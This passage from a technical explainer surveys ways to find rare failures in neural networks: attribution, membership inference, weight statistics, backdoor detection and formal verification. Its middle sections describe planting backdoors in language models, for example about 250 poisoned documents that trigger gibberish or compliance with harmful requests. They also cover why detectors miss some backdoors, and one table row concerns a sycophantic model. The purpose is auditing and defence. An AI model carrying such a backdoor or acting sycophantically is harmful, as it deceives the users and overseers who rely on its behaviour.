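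Their example of a misleading correlation comes from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. A model can learn to look for the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Adding more X-rays of collapsed lungs wouldn't help much if most of them also showed drains. In a sense this is also a kind of scarcity, because the data lacks collapsed lungs without drains, but a developer who only counted collapsed lungs wouldn't notice the shortage.

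Wrong labels can make a good model look bad. If 30% of the night photographs in a collection have the wrong label and a developer splits the collection at random into training and test sets, about 30% of the night photographs in the test set will also have the wrong label. A model that learned to classify every night photograph correctly despite the wrong labels in training would still have a measured error rate of about 30% on those test photographs.

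A few checks can narrow down the cause. Someone with the training set can count the night photographs to see whether they are scarce. Asking several people to relabel a sample will reveal wrong labels, and if careful people can't agree on what the photographs show, the task is probably hard for any model. The developer can also measure the error on the night photographs used for training. Large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so a high error there suggests limited capacity or contradictory labels. A low error suggests that the model fitted those photographs without learning much that applies to new ones, as one would expect if night photographs were scarce.

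### Tracing an output to training examples

Developers can also use training-data attribution to investigate which training examples pushed a model towards a particular output. It estimates how the output would change if someone removed an example and trained the model again. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) stresses that the goal is to find causal influence rather than similarity. Pei's team looked for the training image that most resembled a failing input, but that image may have had little to do with the failure.

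Retraining a large model once for every example is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. The best-known method uses influence functions. For a training example z and a query q,

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where L is the loss on one example and the gradients are with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on q would rise if z were missing.

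For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts the number θ for every input. Its training data are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and its loss is half the squared error, so training sets θ to the average, 2. The gradient for an example is θ minus the example, and H is 1. For the query 1, the gradient is 1, so the influence of the 6 is 1 · (2 − 6) = −4. Dividing by five gives −0.8, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower the loss on the query by 0.8. If we retrain without the 6, θ becomes 1 and the loss falls by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. The formula is right that removing the 6 lowers the loss, but it overestimates the drop because it assumes a small change to the training data, and the 6 is one of only five examples.

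For a language model, H would have a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely reach. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether the approximations work anyway in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself") or a mention of both Warsaw and Poland. They kept the queries that only the model trained on all the data got right. For these queries, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences among the most influential.

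With the best approximation, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property for constructions such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on the pronouns. For facts, the best score was 26% with Wikipedia and 35% with the other training corpus. One method's top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mostly mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 22% were fragments such as a place name and a date.

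Some of these sentences may really have influenced the model, because removing the sentences that state a fact often made no difference. The model trained on Wikipedia answered about 660 of 3,221 questions correctly. With the fact-stating sentences removed from the training data, it lost only 261 of those and gained some others. A few of the gains were on questions about other capitals, which the model stopped answering with "Warsaw" once Warsaw was gone from the training data. If a model can still answer a question without the sentences that state the fact, its answer may not be traceable to any small set of examples.

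Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

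More exact methods exist. *MAGIC* (2025) predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data with a correlation close to 1, while the methods it was compared with often stayed below 0.4. Its predictions were somewhat worse when 20% was removed. Sindlinger and colleagues left *MAGIC* out because it is hard to scale to many queries. They also point out that the effect of removing one example can depend heavily on chance events in training, so even an exact answer for one training run may not hold for another.

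Attribution has a more basic limit for corner cases, because it ranks only examples in the training data, and a rare failure may be caused by missing examples. If a driving model fails on flooded roads because its training data included none, an attribution method will still return a list of images, perhaps of wet roads or lakes. A developer might then wrongly blame those images for the failure.

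### Was the example in the training data?

A tester without the training set can try to judge from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in it, which is called membership inference. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains that the simplest score is the loss, because models tend to have a lower loss on text they have trained on. But some text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so a better score compares the loss with that of a reference model that had similar training without the example.

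Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with as many as a billion parameters, to test how well a strong attack could do. Using 128 reference models per attack, they got AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70 on models that had seen each example only once, as is typical in large training runs. Repetition made members easier to detect. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

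In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had a better reference model than any outsider could get. They took OLMo 2 1B, an open language model whose developers published the training data and its order, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training with some documents swapped in. The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched on length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair to include. The reference was the published model, which had seen the same data apart from the swapped documents.

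In the main group of pairs, the included document became more likely relative to its partner 85% of the time, so a single exposure does leave a trace, but it was too small to identify individual documents. With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members caught only 3.8% of members. If two in every 1,000 documents were members, fewer than 1% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be members. The method caught 79% of documents that appeared eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

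Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. Banaei and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly measure how difficult a document is. The same problem came up with weak slices. A high loss on an unusual input doesn't show that the training data lacked such inputs, because the input may be hard to predict.

Training on related documents also makes it harder to tell whether a model saw a particular document. Training raised the log-probability of scientific papers that the team held out by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers from the same source. Including a paper in the training data added only 0.023 more. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that it isn't always clear what counts as a member of the training set. A paraphrase of a training document is not in the set, and a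 "new" document may overlap heavily with one that is.

Someone investigating a corner case usually needs to know whether the training data contained any flooded roads, rather than one exact document or photograph. Membership inference is much better at judging collections than single items. With the twin as reference, Banaei's team needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. They needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version from before the last stage. All of these tests require comparable documents that the developer is known to have left out, which an outsider investigating a commercial model may not be able to get.

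### Data that ordinary tests do not expose

So far the developer has had a failure or a suspicious document to start from, but someone who tampers with training data can try to leave neither. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added a fixed number of poisoned documents to the training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed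 percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The mislabelled 9s in the DeepXplore experiment were a much larger share, 3% of the training images, but finding them still required a second model trained on correctly labelled data and knowing which digits the first model confused.

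The main experiment used a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The results don't show whether about 250 documents would also be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complicated behaviour.

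If a tester finds an output caused by the trigger, finding the reason for it may be fairly easy. Few clean documents are likely to contain an unusual trigger, so a keyword search of the training data could find the poisoned ones. Getting that first output is harder. Slice discovery can't group failures that haven't occurred, and near misses may do little to guide a gradual search, because when Souly's team tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally. A tester who estimates the failure rate from ordinary inputs will get a figure close to zero, which will be accurate until someone who knows the trigger uses it.

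## What can be learned from a network's weights without running it?

A network's weights and architecture determine all its outputs, so the cause of a rare failure is already in the model before the failure occurs. This is true of backdoors, which cause no failures until their trigger appears, and of rare failures that nobody planted. Weight inspection is therefore attractive to someone who has downloaded a model without its training data and doesn't know which inputs to try. The difficulty is working out which properties of millions of weights matter.

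### Different weights, same function

A single weight usually means nothing by itself. You can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function, as the small network in the first section showed. For example, without a bias, a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 does the same as one with weights of 20 and 0.3. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that a connection is important.

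The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is also arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 64 neurons has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹. Two networks trained separately on the same data may have similar neurons in different positions, so comparing the networks weight by weight can show large differences even when their neurons are similar.

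Networks can also spread one feature over several neurons. Suppose n measures how dark a scene is and r how heavily it is raining. One neuron outputs A = 2n + r and another outputs B = n + 2r. A later neuron can recover the darkness by computing 2A − B = 3n, and another can recover the rain by computing 2B − A = 3r. Because each of the first two neurons responds to both darkness and rain, someone who inspected either one alone would misunderstand what it does.

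As noted in the first section, the weights also don't record how often each input occurs. Inspecting them can still be useful, because some statistics don't depend on the order of the neurons, and weights produced by ordinary training have regularities that arbitrary weights don't.

### Predicting average accuracy

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tested how well summary statistics of a network's weights predict its accuracy. They trained nearly 120,000 small image classifiers, using about 30,000 different training settings for each of four image collections. Each classifier had 4,970 weights, including biases. For each of the four layers, the team calculated the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and, separately, of the biases, which gave 56 numbers per classifier. They then trained a separate model to predict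 test accuracy from those numbers and tested it on classifiers it had not seen.

The predictions of accuracy from the weights had an R² between 0.984 and 0.993. R² is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average accuracy. Predicting from the training settings instead, such as the learning rate, gave an R² of 0.92 to 0.94.

Part of the task was easy, because many of the classifiers had learned almost nothing. On three of the four collections, the most common accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Among the photograph classifiers trained with two popular methods, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to separate those that did little better than guessing (below 0.1) from the successful ones (above 0.1).

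The 56 statistics also contain very little information about what a classifier computes. Shuffling the weights at random within each layer would almost certainly reduce the classifier to guessing, but it wouldn't change any of the statistics or the predicted accuracy. The predictor works because ordinary training doesn't produce shuffled networks, and it detects signs that training went well.

Unterthiner's team also tried a predictor that used all 4,970 weights in order. Multiplying every weight by 2, 10 or 100 changed its predictions by less than 0.05 on average, while multiplying by 0.1 or 0.001 changed them by more than 0.11. The team treats this as a test of consistency, reasoning that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by the same positive number leaves its accuracy the same. That is exactly true only for networks without biases. In a network with biases, guaranteeing the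 same accuracy would require multiplying the second layer's biases by the square of the factor, the third layer's by the cube, and so on. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been justified.

The predictors worked to some extent on unfamiliar networks. When the team trained a predictor on classifiers for one image collection and tested it on classifiers for another, it correctly identified the more accurate network in 80% to 90% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On 216 much larger networks, called ResNets, it was right for 64% to 80% of pairs, depending on which of three widths the networks had. Its predictions matched the ResNets' accuracy on training data slightly better than their accuracy on test data. This is a drawback for testers because a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new inputs.

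### Measures based on eigenvalues

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) analyzed published models instead of training their own. They treated each layer's weights as a matrix W and calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Reordering the neurons does not change these eigenvalues.

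In trained networks, most eigenvalues are small and a few are very large. The number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls roughly in proportion to λ^(−α), so a small α means that very large eigenvalues are relatively common. The theory behind the method links a smaller α to better models. One of the team's main measures averages over the L layers of a network:

α̂ = (1/L) · Σ αₗ · log λₗ,

where αₗ is the exponent for layer l and λₗ is its largest eigenvalue.

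Within families of image classifiers, α̂ followed the reported accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.92 for six VGG models, 0.96 for five ResNets, 0.98 for four DenseNets and 0.89 for a larger set of 19 ResNets. It ranked the five ResNets and the four DenseNets in the correct order, but a random ranking of the four DenseNets would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. The models in a family differ mainly in size, and larger ones are usually more accurate, so a measure could do well just by tracking size.

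The scale problem affects α̂ too. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has an α of 2 in the first layer and 4 in the second. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves every output and both values of α unchanged. But the first λ becomes 100 times larger and the second 100 times smaller, so with base-10 logarithms, α̂ changes by (2 · 2 − 4 · 2)/2 = −2. A company selling a model could therefore change the model's α̂ without changing its outputs. The measure is more trustworthy for comparing models whose developers had no reason to manipulate it.

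A more recent measure uses only the last layer. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived it from a statistical model of training. In its simplest form it is a constant plus

½ · ln(average eigenvalue / geometric mean of the eigenvalues),

and lower values should go with better models. For two eigenvalues of 2 and 2, the second term is 0. For 4 and 1, it is ½ · ln(2.5/2), or about 0.11.

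The measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy on a collection of image classifiers. On language models, the correlation was −0.66 for six models from the Pythia family and −0.77 for six from the Qwen3.5 family. About 9% of random orderings of six models would give a correlation at least as negative as the Pythia result, and about 5% would for the Qwen result. The largest Pythia model is about 30 times the size of the smallest, and the largest Qwen model about 200 times, so ranking the models by size would probably predict accuracy at least as well.

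The measure did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers, or for models that randomly switch off neurons just before the last layer during training. In a separate experiment, Wilson's team followed single models through training and found correlations of 0.93 or higher between the measure and test error. However, they set one constant in the formula using the point in training when test error was lowest. A developer would need test data to do that, and could then measure the error directly.

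### What average accuracy leaves out

All three teams judged their measures mainly against average accuracy or test error, so their results provide little evidence about rare failures. With an R² of 0.984, the typical prediction error is about 13% (√0.016) of the standard deviation in accuracy between networks. If that standard deviation is ten percentage points, the prediction is typically off by 1.3 points, which is more than 100 times the effect of the once-in-10,000 condition from the first section on average accuracy.

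A more accurate predictor wouldn't solve this, because rare failures barely affect the average. A tiny change in the weights can also be enough to cause or remove a rare failure. In the two-input network from the first section, moving the bias from −1.9 to −2 would remove every failure.

Weight statistics may still help a tester spot a badly trained model, which is likely to do worse on both rare and common inputs. Training a predictor to detect one particular kind of rare failure from weights would require many networks with that failure and many without it. Researchers can create such a set for backdoors by planting them, but this is hard to do for natural failures because nobody knows which networks have them.

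### Detecting planted backdoors

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in trained models. Teams received example models, some clean and some with backdoors, and built detectors. The organisers then ran these detectors on hidden models, in separate rounds for different tasks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) gives the results.

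One weight-based detector calculated statistics such as the extremes, averages and eigenvalues of each layer, and used them to train a classifier that separates clean models from backdoored ones. Another used the weights directly, selecting up to 1,000 that best separated the two groups and classifying each model by a weighted sum of their values. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also presents a linear method of this kind, which needs neither the trigger nor the model's outputs.

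The table gives each detector's AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones. A dash means Reese and colleagues give no figure in the same comparison.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
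| 14: game-like control | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: game-like control | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

In most rounds, the weights alone were enough to identify most backdoored models. Analysing them was also fairly quick, and the statistics-based detector took less than an hour in total in six of the seven rounds. But a detector that did well on one set of models sometimes did much worse on another. The linear classifier scored 0.96 on the first set of object detectors but did little better than guessing on the second, where another backdoor detector reached 0.93. The statistics-based detector scored 0.99 in two of the malware rounds and 0.72 in the third.

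The order of the neurons mattered in practice. Many TrojAI models were further trained copies of the same published network, so weights in the same position had roughly the same role in each model, and the linear classifier could compare them one by one. This worked less well on models from another competition, which had started from random weights. The researchers then sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them, so that the order of the neurons no longer mattered. On digit classifiers, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87, and on a set of traffic-sign classifiers, from 0.44 to 0.90.

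Sorting the weights also discards useful information about their positions. On three kinds of model from round 11, which shared starting points, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.94, from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81. A tester therefore needs to know something about a model's history to choose between the sorted and unsorted versions of the detector.

When the statistics-based team kept the data and the trigger the same, detection got worse as the models grew. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, while a small one needs fewer, larger changes that stand out. They also point out that larger models have more weight statistics to consider, so the detector needs more example models to learn from. The programme left models with more than about seven billion parameters largely unexamined.

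### Detectors on unfamiliar models

A detector that learns from examples may learn quirks of those examples. To check this, the organisers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Some of these detectors run the model, while others use only its weights. Most did poorly outside their own round. One team's detectors for the third round did well there but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors did well on the second and fourth rounds and reasonably on the third.

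The organisers also tested detectors on backdoors that didn't always work. In the original round for large language models, every trigger had to produce the planted behaviour more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0. The organisers then tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four dropped to about the level of guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a perfect competition score will carry over to an attacker's model.

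Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. These alarms count as errors in a competition, but they may be useful to someone testing reliability, because a model that depends on the grass could miss a cow on a road. A purely weight-based detector gives only a score, though, and doesn't show which input to try, so the tester would still have to run the model to find the failure.

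Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the architecture, weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers certain training methods based on random features. Detectors can still catch backdoors planted less carefully, but a clean result can't rule out every backdoor.

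### Recovering the training data

Weights depend on the training data, so they might reveal what was in it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find text that could replace the unknown data used to fine-tune a language model. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as well as a large collection of public text to search.

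The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning is the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. Comparing this direction with the gradient for each text in a public collection can identify suitable text, even if the collection contains none of the real training data.

Morris and colleagues tested the chosen text by training a new model on it. The new model sorted news articles by topic with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen text and 88% for the benchmark. A second test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The chosen text lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the benchmark. The method therefore closed about two thirds of the gap to the benchmark in the first test and three quarters in the second.

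This is good evidence that the weights contain information about the general kind of data used, but much weaker evidence that they contain information about rare examples. If one document in 10,000 describes a flood, and its gradient is about as large as the others', it contributes about 0.01% of the average gradient. Text chosen to imitate the overall effect of training could leave out floods and still produce a similar model. The method also requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which an outsider may not have for a commercial model.

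Different datasets can even produce exactly the same weights. The one-weight model in the previous section reached θ = 2 by averaging 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, but training on five 2s gives the same θ, so nobody could tell from θ alone whether the data included an unusual example. In larger networks, each step of ordinary training uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, so two different batches with the same average gradient change the weights in the same way.

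Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. If the same weights could have come from training with or without an example, an inspector can't use them to prove that the developer removed that example's influence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) argues for defining unlearning by the algorithm the developer runs, in a form others can audit.

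### Making weights easier to read

Detectors and statistics reduce a network to a few numbers. A more ambitious aim is to explain what its weights do. Parameter decomposition rewrites a trained network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, ideally so that only a few parts matter for any one input. Another approach is to train a weight-sparse transformer, in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the example with darkness and rain, each would ideally have its own part or neuron, which would make it easier to trace how the network reaches an answer.

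Another approach is to have a large language model read the weights. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, using mostly new networks, more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. In the experiments below, Claude could not run the networks, but it could use a computer for calculations on the language models' weights.

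| Networks | Weights in each | Question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players of Atari games | 13,586 | Which game? | 14 of 20 |
| Four controllers for simple tasks | about 1,500 | Which task? | 13 of 40 |
| Three image generators | 28,000 | Which shape does it draw? | 9 of 15 |
| Three small language models | 7.1 million | Which language? | 5 of 15 |
| The same language models | 7.1 million | Which part copies repeated text? | 15 of 15 |
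| Three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models | 100 million | Which of the two is sycophantic? | 6 of 6 |

The scores alone are misleading, because some correct answers were guesses. Claude answered "English" for all 15 language-model runs, so it was right for the English model and wrong for the ones trained on Python code and on Japanese in Latin letters. Its one answer marked correct for a circle-drawing network described handwritten digits, and the grading rule accepted it because it mentioned a "ring". On the simple control tasks, Claude usually named a well-known task with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network.

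The result on copying is more convincing. Copying is done by an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. Claude multiplied the head's weight matrices and looked for the pattern that copying would produce. Kundu had separately identified the copying head in each model by running the full model. Claude included the right head every time, though it often named others too. It also recognised all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as a check, and still named the game in six of eight attempts when he reordered the neurons in the Atari networks.

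Claude could tell from the weights which inputs each Atari network relied on, but it needed outside information to tell what those inputs meant. Each network's input was the console's 128 bytes of memory. Claude found the bytes with unusually large weights, which were the ones the network relied on most. For Pong and Breakout, it could match them to published descriptions of what each byte stores, such as the position of the ball. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes, but it had no description that fitted them and got the game wrong in all five attempts.

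Kundu did not ask Claude to find a rare failure in any of the experiments. The closest tasks were two repairs of networks that failed every time before Claude edited their weights. One network controlled a car that never reached the top of a hill, and after the edit the car reached it in all 1,024 test runs. The other controlled a lunar lander that hovered instead of landing, and after the edit it landed successfully in 85.6% of runs. Kundu had to run the edited lander network to find out that it still failed about one time in seven.

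## Can the weights be used to prove that no rare input causes a failure?

Summary statistics of the weights are too coarse to reveal a rare failure, but the weights can also be used for exact reasoning. In formal verification, a program called a verifier uses the weights to work out which outputs are possible over a whole region of inputs. A proof covers every input in that region, including any that are too rare for a tester to find by sampling. It also doesn't require an estimate of how often each input occurs, because if no input in the region fails, the failure rate there is zero whatever the distribution.

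### What a verifier tries to prove

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet there. For the small network from the first section, 1 − 20 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), one property is that the output is at least 0.9 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. This property is false because the input (1, 1) gives −1. Such an input is called a counterexample.

Suppose we limit both inputs to between 0 and 0.95. The sum inside the neuron then can't exceed 0, so the neuron stays off and the output is always 1. This proves the property for 90% of the original square without running any tests.

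A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a search for counterexamples can be complete without being sound. A tester that declares a property true whenever the search finds nothing will accept every true property, but also any false one whose counterexamples the search missed.

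### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method is to calculate the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that both receive the same input x:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, with x between 0 and 1.

The two terms cancel, so y is always 0.5. Interval bounds don't show this because they give only a range for each neuron. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the bounds allow the first minus the second to be anything from −1 to 1. Adding 0.5 gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for y.

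This range is correct but too wide to prove that y is positive. Its lower end would require the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 1, which is impossible because both have the same input. A real network has thousands of dependencies like this between neurons, and the excess width can grow with every layer.

One fix is to keep each neuron's output as a formula in x. Since x is never negative here, both neurons output x, so y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5.

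If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the neurons may be on or off, and no single straight line describes them. A verifier can instead enclose each neuron between two lines. On this range,

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

Using the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second gives y ≥ 0.5x − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5 = 0. This bound is better than −0.5, but it still doesn't prove that y is above 0. A lower line of 0 is also valid for the first neuron, but using it instead of 0.5x would bring the bound back to −0.5.

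Splitting the problem into cases finishes the proof. If x is at least 0, both neurons are on and y = 0.5. If x is at most 0, both are off and y is again 0.5.

### Why the cases multiply

One split was enough because the two neurons share an input. In general, each ReLU neuron can be on or off independently, so n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 · 10⁹⁰ cases.

A verifier can also split the input range into pieces. In the example with x between 0 and 1, interval bounds on a piece of width w put y between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, so dividing the range into thirds is enough to prove that y is positive. Dividing every input into thirds gives 243 pieces for a network with five inputs, and about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ for one that takes a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers.

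A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably no method always does. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that, for properties defined by simple linear inequalities, deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. They did this by turning 3-SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their opposites. The question is whether some choice of values makes at least one item in every clause true.

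With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can check a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For each clause in the puzzle, the network computes a value that is 0 if all three items are false and 1 otherwise. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the values for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is already this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

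The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz's team built a verifier called Reluplex that splits on a neuron only when it can't settle the question otherwise. In tests on networks with 300 ReLU neurons, splitting on about 10% of them often produced bounds that fixed all the others as on or off. The worst case still matters because a verifier may run out of time on the next network, and its developers can't guarantee that it won't.

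Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But a proof that no counterexample exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases, so users often have to trust the verifier.

### What current tools can settle

The strongest current tools combine bounds with splitting, an approach called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance by following gradients.
2. Enclose every neuron between lines and calculate bounds on the output. If the bounds satisfy the condition, the property is proved.
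3. If not, split the problem in two, for example by assuming that one neuron is on in the first case and off in the second.
4. Calculate bounds for each case, discard the cases that are proved, and split the others again until none is left or time runs out.

α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, also uses gradients to adjust the slopes of the lines, which is how it would find the useful 0.5x in the example above. It processes many cases at once on a graphics card.

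An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of them (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

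The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of problems. For VGG16, the time limit is an average.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
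| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it had only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than ReLU.

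These percentages also don't measure the share of images on which a network is reliable. The CIFAR-100 and transformer problems exclude images that a simpler method could already prove safe, and the transformer problems also exclude images on which an attack had succeeded. The network failed in every traffic-sign problem that α,β-CROWN settled.

The competition also tested the worst-case theory directly, using 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles of up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100. Many individual 3-SAT puzzles are not hard to solve, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

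Verifiers can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems designed to contain well-hidden counterexamples. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. This result is hard to trust because ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere and the transformer set contains few if any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

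### Small regions around chosen inputs

For image classifiers, most properties are about robustness. The label must stay the same throughout a region containing every image that differs from a chosen photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. In the transformer problems, each colour value could change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

Such a proof can rule out every adversarial input within the limit, which no amount of testing can do. It would also rule out a backdoor whose trigger was that faint, but not one triggered by a white square in the corner of the picture. The proof doesn't apply to other photographs. If a driving model was never given images of flooded roads, a proof about a photograph of a dry road doesn't show how the model will behave on a flooded one. Like a metamorphic test, a robustness proof shows that the label stays the same but not that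 it is correct.

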